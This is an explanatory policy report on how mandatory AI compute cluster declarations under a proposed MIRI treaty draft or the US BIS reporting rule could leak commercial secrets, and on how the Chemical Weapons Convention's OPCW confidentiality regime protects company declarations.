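# Protecting commercially sensitive information in mandatory compute cluster declarations

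## What would a compute cluster declaration contain, and who would see it?

A compute cluster declaration is a legally required report of a large group of AI chips. The company that runs the chips (the operator) would report them to its government, which would report them to an international body under a treaty. Proposals for an international limit on AI development rely on such reports because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, and a body that knows where the chips are can check how they are used. No treaty of this kind is known to be in force.

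An AI chip is a processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), designed mainly for training or running AI models. A compute cluster is a set of these chips, in one place or on one network, that can work on a single task. Chips vary widely in speed, so most proposals convert them into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data center GPU that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

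The national authority is the government office that collects the declarations. The secretariat is the treaty body's permanent staff, who receive the declarations and carry out inspections. Either may keep a register, which is the collected declarations.

### The register in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted treaty language for a register of this kind. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and say they are not policymakers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues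 (2025) set out MIRI's case for a closely related agreement. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they list leaks of sensitive information through verification among its risks.

The treaty's reporting threshold is low. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines a covered cluster as any with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they run workloads together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty to report would probably apply to universities and mid-sized firms as well as the large AI companies.

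Article V of the MIRI draft gives each state 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit its register. For the chips in every covered cluster the register must include:

- the location
- the type of chip
- the quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the interconnects, meaning the network links that join the chips

States must update their declarations at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and the transfer may not go ahead unless the secretariat has had the chance to observe it. In an emergency, the transfer can happen first, with notice and checks afterwards. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the secretariat certifies their destruction.

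The list doesn't include an operator's future plans, but the treaty body would still learn a good deal about them. Under Article VI, it would track new chips from fabrication through sale to installation, so it would know of a large delivery before the operator switched the chips on. Article VII goes beyond the register by allowing the secretariat to ask operators what workloads their chips are running.

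The list could also grow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that reporting thresholds so far measure only computing speed, and recommends covering any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Operators would then presumably have to declare memory too.

### The confidentiality clause

Article X of the MIRI draft requires one division of the secretariat, Information Consolidation, to "take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets and other confidential information" that it learns in implementing the treaty. That division receives intelligence from member states and reports from whistleblowers. The clause does not mention Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards, the division that seems more likely to keep the register. A generous reader might extend the duty to the whole secretariat, but the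 wording does not require it.

The clause also does not define "commercial secret" or specify who decides whether a given fact is one. It sets no levels of sensitivity and does not limit which staff may see a record. It sets no penalty for leaks and gives the operator no way to mark its data as confidential or object to its release.

Article V has no rule protecting chip registers comparable to the treaty's rules for other kinds of information. Article IV bars the treaty body from sharing what it knows about declared training runs unless it finds a violation, and Article X makes it a violation of the treaty to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authorization. The drafters leave most details to annexes that they have not written in full, so an annex could fill this gap, as one does in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

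### The American reporting proposal

The United States came close to a domestic version. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have carried out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. BIS said in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the purpose was to assess defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on preparing industry for national defense, for its power to demand answers.

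The BIS proposal set its cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, with networking above 300 gigabits a second between machines. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 10²⁰ operations a second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6,300 times the MIRI threshold. The proposal did not specify a number format, and chips run faster on shorter numbers, so fewer chips could have met the threshold. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds, which covered AI models as well as clusters.

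A company above the reporting threshold would have emailed BIS every quarter, with deadlines on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. Each notice had to include activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, so the first email could have been brief, with the sensitive detail in the answers. The Federal Register text lists topics for those questions that concern AI models: training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the results of safety tests. BIS could have added other topics.

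BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how it should collect and store it. It also promised to treat every submission as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 is much firmer than the MIRI clause because it prohibits publication or disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. But it applies to American officials, so a treaty body that received the same data would need its own rules.

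LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the rule could have carried civil and criminal penalties. It expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it.

President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to *L-MARS* (2025), a paper on legal question-answering software. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observed soon afterwards that many rules made under the order stayed in place until the agencies rescinded them. This did not apply to the BIS rule, which had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. No final rule or formal withdrawal is known.

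BIS used compulsion once, in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order. At least some firms have therefore had a legal duty to give the US government information under the order.

Newer reporting duties have come mainly through export controls. BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule requires an export license when a supplier knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at roughly 750 H100s. Shipments to Indonesia,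 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

No government is known to require every large operator on its territory to declare its clusters, but some have adopted or proposed more limited measures. The chip deals that the United States made with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025 included reporting requirements for selected users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The same overview describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have BIS require location tracking for exported chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power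 use, though the source for this is a brief report in The Vanguard USA.

### Three operators

The difference between the two schemes is easier to see in a hypothetical country with three operators, each with one well-networked cluster on one site. Operator A has 120,000 H100-equivalents and plans to have 240,000 within a year. Operator B has 40,000 and operator C has 4,000.

| Operator | H100-equivalents | 16-bit operations a second | Above the MIRI threshold? | Above the BIS threshold? |
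|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, now | 120,000 | 1.19 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| A, planned | 240,000 | 2.38 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| B | 40,000 | 3.96 × 10¹⁹ | Yes | No |
| C | 4,000 | 3.96 × 10¹⁸ | Yes | No |

Suppose that A adds 30,000 H100-equivalents each quarter. Under the MIRI draft, the quarterly register would show totals of 150,000, 180,000, 210,000 and 240,000, and notice would be due at least 14 days before each delivery. Under a rule like the BIS proposal, A would describe its plans for the next six months in a single notice, so the national authority could learn of about half the year's expansion before any of the new chips arrived. This rule would give earlier notice than the MIRI draft but cover fewer companies, since B and C would not have to report unless they planned to cross the threshold within six months.

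### The path of operator A's record

Suppose the country joins a treaty like the MIRI draft. Engineers and finance staff at company A already know the chip count, and the chip supplier, the builder of the site and the electricity company each know part of the picture. Any of them could leak what they know before a declaration exists, but the declaration gathers the scattered information into one document. Article X also voids non-disclosure agreements that would stop an employee from reporting a suspected violation. The draft requires states to report but does not specify how they should get the figures from their operators, so a national law would have to set out the process.

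The national authority would hold the records of A, B and C together. Its officials or contractors could disclose them, and an intruder could copy them from its systems. Other ministries might ask for the figures for their own purposes, and a journalist or competitor might file a freedom-of-information request. If companies reported by email, as BIS proposed, one misaddressed message could expose a whole filing.

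The secretariat would hold A's record alongside those of operators in every other member state. Staff who track chips and staff who verify how chips are used would both need A's record. One of them could pass it to a former employer or a home government. The combined records would also be a far more attractive target for hackers than any one country's files.

Under the draft, other states would not automatically receive the register, but they could obtain parts of it. Article V provides for sharing information with member states while governments move their chips into declared facilities. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving governments coordinate on routing, custody and receipt. In a dispute, the Executive Council, the treaty body's governing committee, must provide "appropriate information" that it holds, but the draft does not define "appropriate".

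The Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China, which they describe as the centers of most frontier AI development. Under either plan, officials from the countries where A's strongest rivals are likely to be based would oversee the secretariat, and A would find it very hard to trace a leak to one of them. Location is also sensitive because Article XII allows member states, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack clusters being used to develop superintelligence.

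Inspectors would see more than the register contains. Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification, which may involve resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning A's declared workloads at the treaty body's own facility. When a state requests a challenge inspection over suspected dangerous activity, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, and both states must approve the team. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty, but the wording leaves open whether this covers A's information. Inspectors who have learned how A wires its cluster will still know it after they leave the job, and Article X does not require former staff to keep such information confidential.

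## Which declared facts would help a competitor?

A leaked declaration costs operator A money only if someone can act on it. A rival AI developer would like to know what models A can train and where it will build next. Chip suppliers, utilities and landowners could charge A more if they knew how badly it needed what they sell. Investors could trade on news of A's growth before it became public.

Power capacity, tenants (the companies that rent computing from an operator) and expansion plans are in the table below but aren't on the MIRI draft's list for the register. The treaty body or a government could still learn about them through inspections, questions about workloads or a rule like the BIS proposal.

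| Declared fact | Who gains most | What they could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Rival developers, landowners | Compete for nearby land and grid connections, or raise the price of adjoining plots | Until construction is visible |
| Power capacity | Rival developers, utilities | Estimate the chip count, or judge how much more power A will need | Until permits or cooling equipment reveal it |
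| Chip type and count | Rival developers, competing chip suppliers | Estimate what A can train, or aim a sales offer at A | A few months while A is growing |
| Interconnect | Rival developers, network suppliers | Judge whether the whole site can train one model, or copy the design | About one generation of hardware |
| Serial numbers | Chip suppliers, resellers | Trace chips to their first buyer, or estimate a competitor's output if the numbers run in sequence | As long as the chips are in use |
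| Tenants | Rival cloud companies, investors | Bid for the tenant's business, or judge how far A depends on one customer | Until the tenant announces the deal or the contract ends |
| Expansion plans | All of the above | Buy land first, reserve chips, raise prices or trade shares | One to four years |

The last column is a judgment based mainly on how long data centers take to build. Build times range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt (2026), which reported on a map of large sites by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

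A's chip supplier knows what it has sold to A, but not how many chips A buys from other suppliers. A's declaration would include those chips.

### From chip count to training capacity

Suppose a rival learns that A has 120,000 H100-equivalents. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real training run achieves only a fraction of their maximum speed. With 40% utilization and a run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the total at the H100's 16-bit speed is:

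120,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The rival can turn this into a rough model size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a short piece of text). If A follows the common practice of using about 20 tokens per parameter, it could train a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. A might well choose a different balance, so this is only a rough estimate.

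The operation count is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On that assumption, A's total would be 7.4 × 10²⁶. The rival would also have to guess A's utilization, the length of the run and the share of the cluster that A keeps for serving customers.

The rival would learn more from A's plan to reach 240,000 H100-equivalents within a year. If A trains the same way as before, it can perform twice the operations in the same time with twice the capacity, so the rival can expect A's largest possible run to double, even if it has misjudged the size of both runs. It also learns roughly when this will happen. The rival can test any models A may already have released from its present cluster, but it can't test a model that A will train next year. With a year's warning, it could order more chips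 or bring forward its own release.

Suppliers could use the plan too. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, at 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Epoch defines its H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, but this gives the same count as the 16-bit unit for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At the Colossus 2 ratio, A's expansion would need about 100 megawatts. Epoch estimates the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so A would spend about $3.9 billion. A utility or landowner who knew that A had to find 100 megawatts within a year would have a strong bargaining position.

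### How much is already public

Outsiders can already estimate much of what operators would declare. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of data center activity that draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Its customers use the model for forecasting and business intelligence. The facts therefore have commercial value, but operators no longer fully control who has them.

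Epoch AI publishes similar information for free. Its database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and names the owners of the largest sites.

Epoch's researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. They confirm that it is a data center by looking for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can draw. Air-quality permits provide a check, since they usually list the backup generators. The researchers usually don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They then divide the site's power by the power each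 chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

The estimates are good but far from exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, though Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A rival using this method would put A's 120,000 H100-equivalents between about 86,000 and 168,000, before allowing for mistakes about the chip type.

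Larger errors also occur. Epoch's researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Public trackers can also disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, pointed out that Epoch found Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

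Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to an article reposted on Poliverso that quotes Epoch's website. If both figures are about right, large data centers are quickly becoming harder to hide.

Epoch's coverage of clusters is weaker below 100 megawatts. At the Colossus 2 ratio, operator A would use about 100 megawatts, operator B 34 and operator C between three and four. Public trackers would probably find A and miss C. Under the MIRI draft, C would therefore have to disclose information that is less public than A's, although fewer competitors would care about it.

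Companies also publish figures themselves. Elon Musk said that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, according to TechSpot. The 2024 impact report from Crusoe, a data center developer, gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Financial disclosures tend to be less specific. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion this year, mainly on data centers and chips, but that total doesn't show how many chips Amazon has at any one site.

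Some of the declared facts are hard to find from outside. Satellite images can't show serial numbers or the network links between machines. Tenants are also hard to identify, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a building it has otherwise fully analyzed. It also doesn't list a planned data center until construction has started, so A's earliest plans would stay hidden.

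### What developers hide from local governments

Many data center developers try hard to keep new projects quiet, including by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which limit what the officials may tell the public. According to the AI Now Institute, University of Mary Washington researchers Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had a data center or a proposal for one. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), a report distributed by NPR, gives the same numbers but counts projects instead of localities.

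Smaller counts from other states are similar. The Minnesota Star Tribune asked 12 cities with known data center proposals whether anyone in government had signed an NDA, and only four had never signed one, Government Technology reported. In Wisconsin, local governments signed NDAs for four of seven major projects, according to Construction Owners. The other three were also handled secretively, but without a formal agreement.

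These non-disclosure agreements cover several of the facts in the table. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reported that those in Virginia often cover a project's size, its energy and water demand and sometimes the company's name. Culpeper County signed one with a party identified only as "The Company". In Farmington, Minnesota, officials agreed not to share what the developer considered confidential, including discussions of utility capacity, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025). Secrecy about power extends to utility regulators. Members of Congress complained in *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025) that this secrecy kept the public from seeing the full picture of electricity use and costs.

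Developers mainly want to protect their bargaining position. Secrecy can help them get better deals on land and subsidies or play one location off against another, according to the Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). In Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026), a communications executive who works with developers says they also want to protect information about possible tenants, financing and engineering plans, some of which may contain trade secrets. She adds that construction workers usually tell the whole town anyway.

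Most of this secrecy loses its value once the deal is done. A landowner who has already sold to A can't raise the price. The MIRI register would list chips in existing clusters, so the developer would normally have finished these negotiations before the first declaration. Even a rule like the BIS proposal, which covers the next six months, would seldom reveal a new building early, because even the fastest large sites take more than a year to build. Such a rule could reveal that A was about to fill an existing building with new chips, which satellite images probably wouldn't show.

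The chief executive of Applied Digital, a listed data center company, gave Michigan Public a different reason for using NDAs, which is to keep officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. A possible new campus can be "material non-public information", meaning news that could move the share price. The same concern would apply to a national authority or secretariat that received A's plans, because its staff could trade on them.

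NDAs also protect developers from public opposition, so their popularity doesn't prove that competitors would use the information. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana negotiated a $10 billion data center without an NDA and posted the land, water and power agreements on its website. The parish president said NDAs were unnecessary unless a company was going to share proprietary information.

Several of the largest companies have now given up NDAs with local governments. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them. Amazon followed in October, the day after Representative Jamie Raskin asked it for copies of its agreements and asked whether officials had used them to refuse public-records requests. Infobae reported that Amazon's existing NDAs remain in force. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*, the new policy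 also covers public utilities, but for projects that another developer starts, Amazon promises only to try to limit the effect of that developer's NDA. OpenAI made a similar pledge in November and kept narrow protections for confidential business information, according to Saxena.

State legislatures have moved more slowly. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against these NDAs, but by August 2026 only Delaware's had passed the legislature (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would bar state and local bodies from signing NDAs that restrict public access to information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more. The state House passed it 37 to 3 on 24 June (LegiScan, 2026, *DE SB312*), but it is unclear whether the governor has signed it. In August, Pennsylvania's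 governor banned the agreements for data center projects at agencies he oversees. A bill there has passed the House, but the Senate had not considered it when Spotlight PA (2026) reported on it that month.

The companies' pledges suggest that they can build without hiding a project's existence or its power demand from the public. OpenAI's exception suggests that they still want to keep some details private, probably including tenants and engineering designs.

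### Ownership and use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes declarations of who owns large AI clusters as less sensitive than declarations of what the owners do with them.

Their main reason is that, under their scheme, a declaration of use would contain an AI company's core intellectual property, including model weights, training code, and data from training and use. A competitor that stole the weights would have a working model, whereas one that learned the size of the company's data center would still have to buy chips and develop its own model. The working paper proposes technology that would let inspectors check declarations of use without seeing the secrets in them, and treats the same protection as optional for declarations of ownership.

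This comparison seems right, and most of the MIRI register is ownership data. But ownership data can still be valuable. The training calculation above uses only a chip count and some reasonable assumptions, and it lets a rival estimate the largest model A could train. A tenant list doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it shows who uses the chips but not what for. Baker and colleagues also don't discuss expansion plans, which are probably the most useful item in the table to a competitor.

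### Why the whole register is more sensitive

Someone who obtained the whole register would learn more than the separate entries could show. A competitor that finds three of an operator's sites through satellite images can't be sure that there isn't a fourth. A complete register would list every site and show the operator's total capacity and its growth every quarter. A chip supplier could count the chips that every other supplier had in service and see which customers were switching. Serial numbers would let it follow individual chips from one operator to another.

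One operator's entry can also reveal another's. Suppose the government in the three-operator example publishes only the national total of 164,000 H100-equivalents. B subtracts its own 40,000 and knows that A and C have 124,000 between them. A satellite estimate of A, with a likely range of 86,000 to 168,000, is too imprecise for B to learn much about C. But if A's exact figure of 120,000 leaks, B can calculate that C has 4,000. Publishing totals instead of company figures therefore gives limited protection in a country with few operators.

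### Commercial harm and physical danger

A list of data centers could also help someone attack them. An attacker would care about each site's exact address, power supply and importance, but would have little use for A's financing or tenant list. A complete register would be particularly helpful because it would include small or little-known sites and show where a country's computing power is concentrated.

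Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use ownership declarations to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger. The precedent shows that rival states can accept this risk when they want an agreement. It is less reassuring about terrorists, who may be harder to deter. It also does not address commercial harm, because the bases had no business competitors.

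The two harms also call for different protection. Commercial information loses value over time, so a government could publish A's chip count after two years with little harm to A, but the address would still be as useful to an attacker as on the first day. Disclosing locations adds less risk for the largest sites, which anyone can already look up, than for the many smaller clusters above the 16-chip threshold. Governments may want to keep those smaller clusters' locations secret for security, even if the operators have no commercial objection to releasing them.

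## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention protect what companies declare?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons, each member state collects figures from private companies on the chemicals they produce, process, consume and trade. The state then sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose secretariat checks them through inspections. Operator A's record would follow much the same path under a compute treaty.

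In its annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 193 member states, 80 of which had a total of 5,502 industrial facilities to declare. Most of these facilities, 4,617, were plants making organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's control lists. Inspectors carried out 200 industrial inspections that year.

Unlike the MIRI draft, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed annex on confidentiality, OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex sets out the principles, and the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2017) turns them into procedures. Member states can change the policy at their yearly conference without renegotiating the treaty, as they did in 2005 and 2017.

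### What the secretariat collects and stores

The OPCW annex allows the secretariat to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time, and the rules must specify as precisely as possible what states have to provide. Inspectors have the same limit on site, and they may not record anything they happen to learn that is unrelated to compliance.

A state that supplies information about itself can designate it as confidential. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can also treat information as confidential if there is reason to expect a leak would harm the state or the working of the treaty. Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General must consider whether a leak could harm companies or give one company an advantage over others. These factors are weighed against the needs of verification and the benefits of telling the public how the treaty is working.

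Companies have no right to mark a document as confidential themselves and must rely on their national authority to do it. If the authority forgets, the policy still bars the OPCW from releasing the document without clearance, because that rule also covers unclassified information. But the document may receive weaker protection inside the organisation until someone notices the mistake.

The secretariat must store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows. The policy requires a coding system for this, so a file would presumably show a code in place of the plant's name. Someone who saw a page of production figures would then need a second record to find out which plant they came from.

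Under the OPCW annex, photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need for only one facility can stay there under lock and key. Inspectors can read them during a visit. National authorities may also store some records themselves.

An inspected state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. The state must still demonstrate compliance. Under the OPCW policy, it can't keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider the fact relevant after consulting the state.

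The policy also covers information that leaves a plant by accident. Chemical traces on an inspector's clothes or instruments could reveal something about a production process, so inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their equipment or leave personal belongings outside. If nothing else works, the equipment can stay at the plant, but there is no equivalent precaution for what inspectors remember.

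### Who can open a file

Access to confidential files at the OPCW depends on need to know, and seniority alone doesn't grant it. Each job has a formal description that specifies how much access it requires, and OPCW policy calls for written permission, case by case, before anyone sees information in the highest grade.

The secretariat must record who opened each confidential file and when, and must regularly audit access to computer files. Copying a document in the highest grade normally requires the consent of a second, senior official, and each copy has a number. These records can narrow the list of suspects after a leak, but they can't stop an authorized employee from passing on what a file contains.

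States also learn in advance who will see their information. The OPCW annex requires the secretariat to notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee for confidential information about activities there. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement. The state has time to raise concerns, but this part of the annex doesn't let it veto the clearance.

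Under a compute treaty with the same rule, operator A's government could learn that a former employee of A's main rival was about to gain access to A's file. A would find out only if its government passed on the notice, which a national law could require.

Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. The annex separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. A former inspector who disclosed such information in the sixth year after leaving would therefore violate the annex but not the personal agreement. Under OPCW policy, the Director-General reviews the agreement for possible use in legal action when considering a serious breach, so its expiry could matter in court.

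The policy extends similar duties to people outside the secretariat. Laboratories that analyze samples and experts who need confidential information must sign secrecy agreements, and the secretariat must inform the state concerned of their access.

### The three grades

The OPCW policy sorts confidential information into three grades according to the damage a leak could do to the treaty, to a state or to private parties, including companies.

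| Grade | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | A leak would be prejudicial to one of these interests | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | A leak may cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, general information on costs and sales, inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | A leak would cause serious damage, including to commercial secrecy | Samples, site plans, process diagrams, detailed customer lists |

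The examples are only a guide. A company's declaration can fall into any of the three grades, depending on how sensitive its state considers the information. The policy doesn't quantify "substantial" or "serious" damage, so two states could reasonably grade the same production total differently.

Customer lists get the strongest protection. The policy treats a detailed list of customers, with the quantity sold to each, as information that inspectors normally need only during a visit, and in most cases the list can stay at the plant. The closest equivalent for operator A would be a list of its tenants and the number of chips each one rents.

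A state chooses the grade for any information it supplies. If it sends ungraded information that looks confidential, the Director-General assigns a provisional grade and asks the state to confirm or change it. Inspectors must treat sensitive information they receive during a visit as Highly Protected unless the state tells them otherwise.

When secretariat staff write a document, they propose a grade and the Director-General makes the final decision. The document must normally have at least the grade of its most sensitive source. It needs a higher one if combining the sources makes the information more sensitive. This rule would suit a compute register, because a secretariat could give each entry the middle grade and the whole register the highest.

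Grades last indefinitely unless the state sets an end date when it supplies the information. The secretariat can't lower or remove a grade without the state's written consent. Even after a grade is removed, publishing the document requires separate approval.

The OPCW's "Highly Protected" classification has proved durable. Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the organisation, and one of them asked for its name to be classified this way. The OPCW still called that state "a State Party" in its annual report for 2024, although all eight had destroyed their declared stockpiles by July 2023.

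### Declarations go to other governments

A state that marks its declaration Highly Protected can make other member states handle it more carefully, but it can't stop them from receiving it. The OPCW annex requires the secretariat to provide member states routinely with each state's initial and annual declarations, so that they can be confident that the others are complying. The OPCW policy describes this as an "unquestionable need to know".

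The public doesn't have the same access as governments. The OPCW may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but it normally needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state. The treaty therefore gives a chemical company's foreign competitor no right to read its declaration, although the competitor's government has that right. Freedom-of-information laws may separately apply to copies in national files.

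The secretariat routinely shares only declarations, certain general reports and other information that the treaty requires all members to receive. A customer list that inspectors read at a plant and left there would not go to other governments. If an inspection report contains sensitive facts, the annex requires the secretariat to put them into a less sensitive form, where necessary, before sending them to other states.

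Governments that receive declarations must treat them as confidential and use them only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. As a rule, they should protect the information at least as well as comparable information of their own. If the OPCW asks, they must explain how they handle it and name the people who have received it. These duties would forbid a government from passing a declaration to a company it wanted to help. But the government would have to enforce the rule against its own officials, and the company that supplied the information would probably struggle to prove that it had been passed on.

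### Sending a declaration securely

For years the safest way to deliver a declaration was by hand. Under the guidance in OPCW (2008), states were to make an appointment and send an accredited representative to a particular room at headquarters. Two staff members checked the representative's identity card, and the secretariat gave a signed receipt. The OPCW asked states not to send classified information by email, post, courier or fax because it couldn't guarantee that nobody had seen the information on the way.

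This was much stricter than the emailed notices in the BIS proposal. The OPCW policy does allow electronic delivery, including email, if secure procedures ensure that a document reaches the right place, that only authorized people can read it and that the recipient can verify who sent it.

States can now send declarations through an online service, the Secure Information Exchange System. By the end of 2024 it had 126 active users from 66 states, about a third of the membership, according to the OPCW annual report. The secretariat also recorded a high volume of phishing and malware attacks that year, some of them sophisticated and aimed at particular employees. Secure delivery is therefore not enough, since an attacker may find it easier to steal a declaration after it arrives.

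### What happens after a breach

Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorized disclosure, such as an employee telling one chemical company about another's production plans, is a breach, even if it was unintentional and caused no harm. Staff can also violate their duties without leaking anything, for example by ignoring the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of a leak.

The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is enough evidence of a violation or if a member state alleges a breach. A company can't require an investigation, so it would have to convince its government to make the allegation. In its complaint, the government should, if possible, describe the information, when and where the breach occurred, and the damage it expects.

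The Director-General first considers whether the evidence, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If so, the employee may lose access to certain information, be suspended or stop receiving pay while the investigation continues. Investigators can interview staff and examine records. They may also consult companies, but only those that a state concerned has nominated.

If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send an interim report to the states involved. The final report assesses how serious the breach was, taking into account whether it was deliberate and whether anyone gained a competitive advantage. Other member states can ask for a version without the confidential details.

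Current OPCW employees face discipline under the staff rules. Former employees can receive a written censure, lose certain financial benefits such as those from the OPCW's provident fund, or be barred from working there again. These penalties might not deter someone who could earn far more by selling the information.

A criminal case is harder because OPCW staff can have immunity for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General can waive it, including for former staff, but only when a serious breach has caused damage and the investigation has identified who was responsible. A member state would then have to bring the case under its own law. Under the policy, states should make this possible, but each decides whether its courts have jurisdiction.

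If a government leaks the information, the Director-General can ask it for an explanation and take the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller governing body of member states. The government must also take appropriate legal action, possibly against its own officials. The policy sets no specific penalty for a government that fails to do so.

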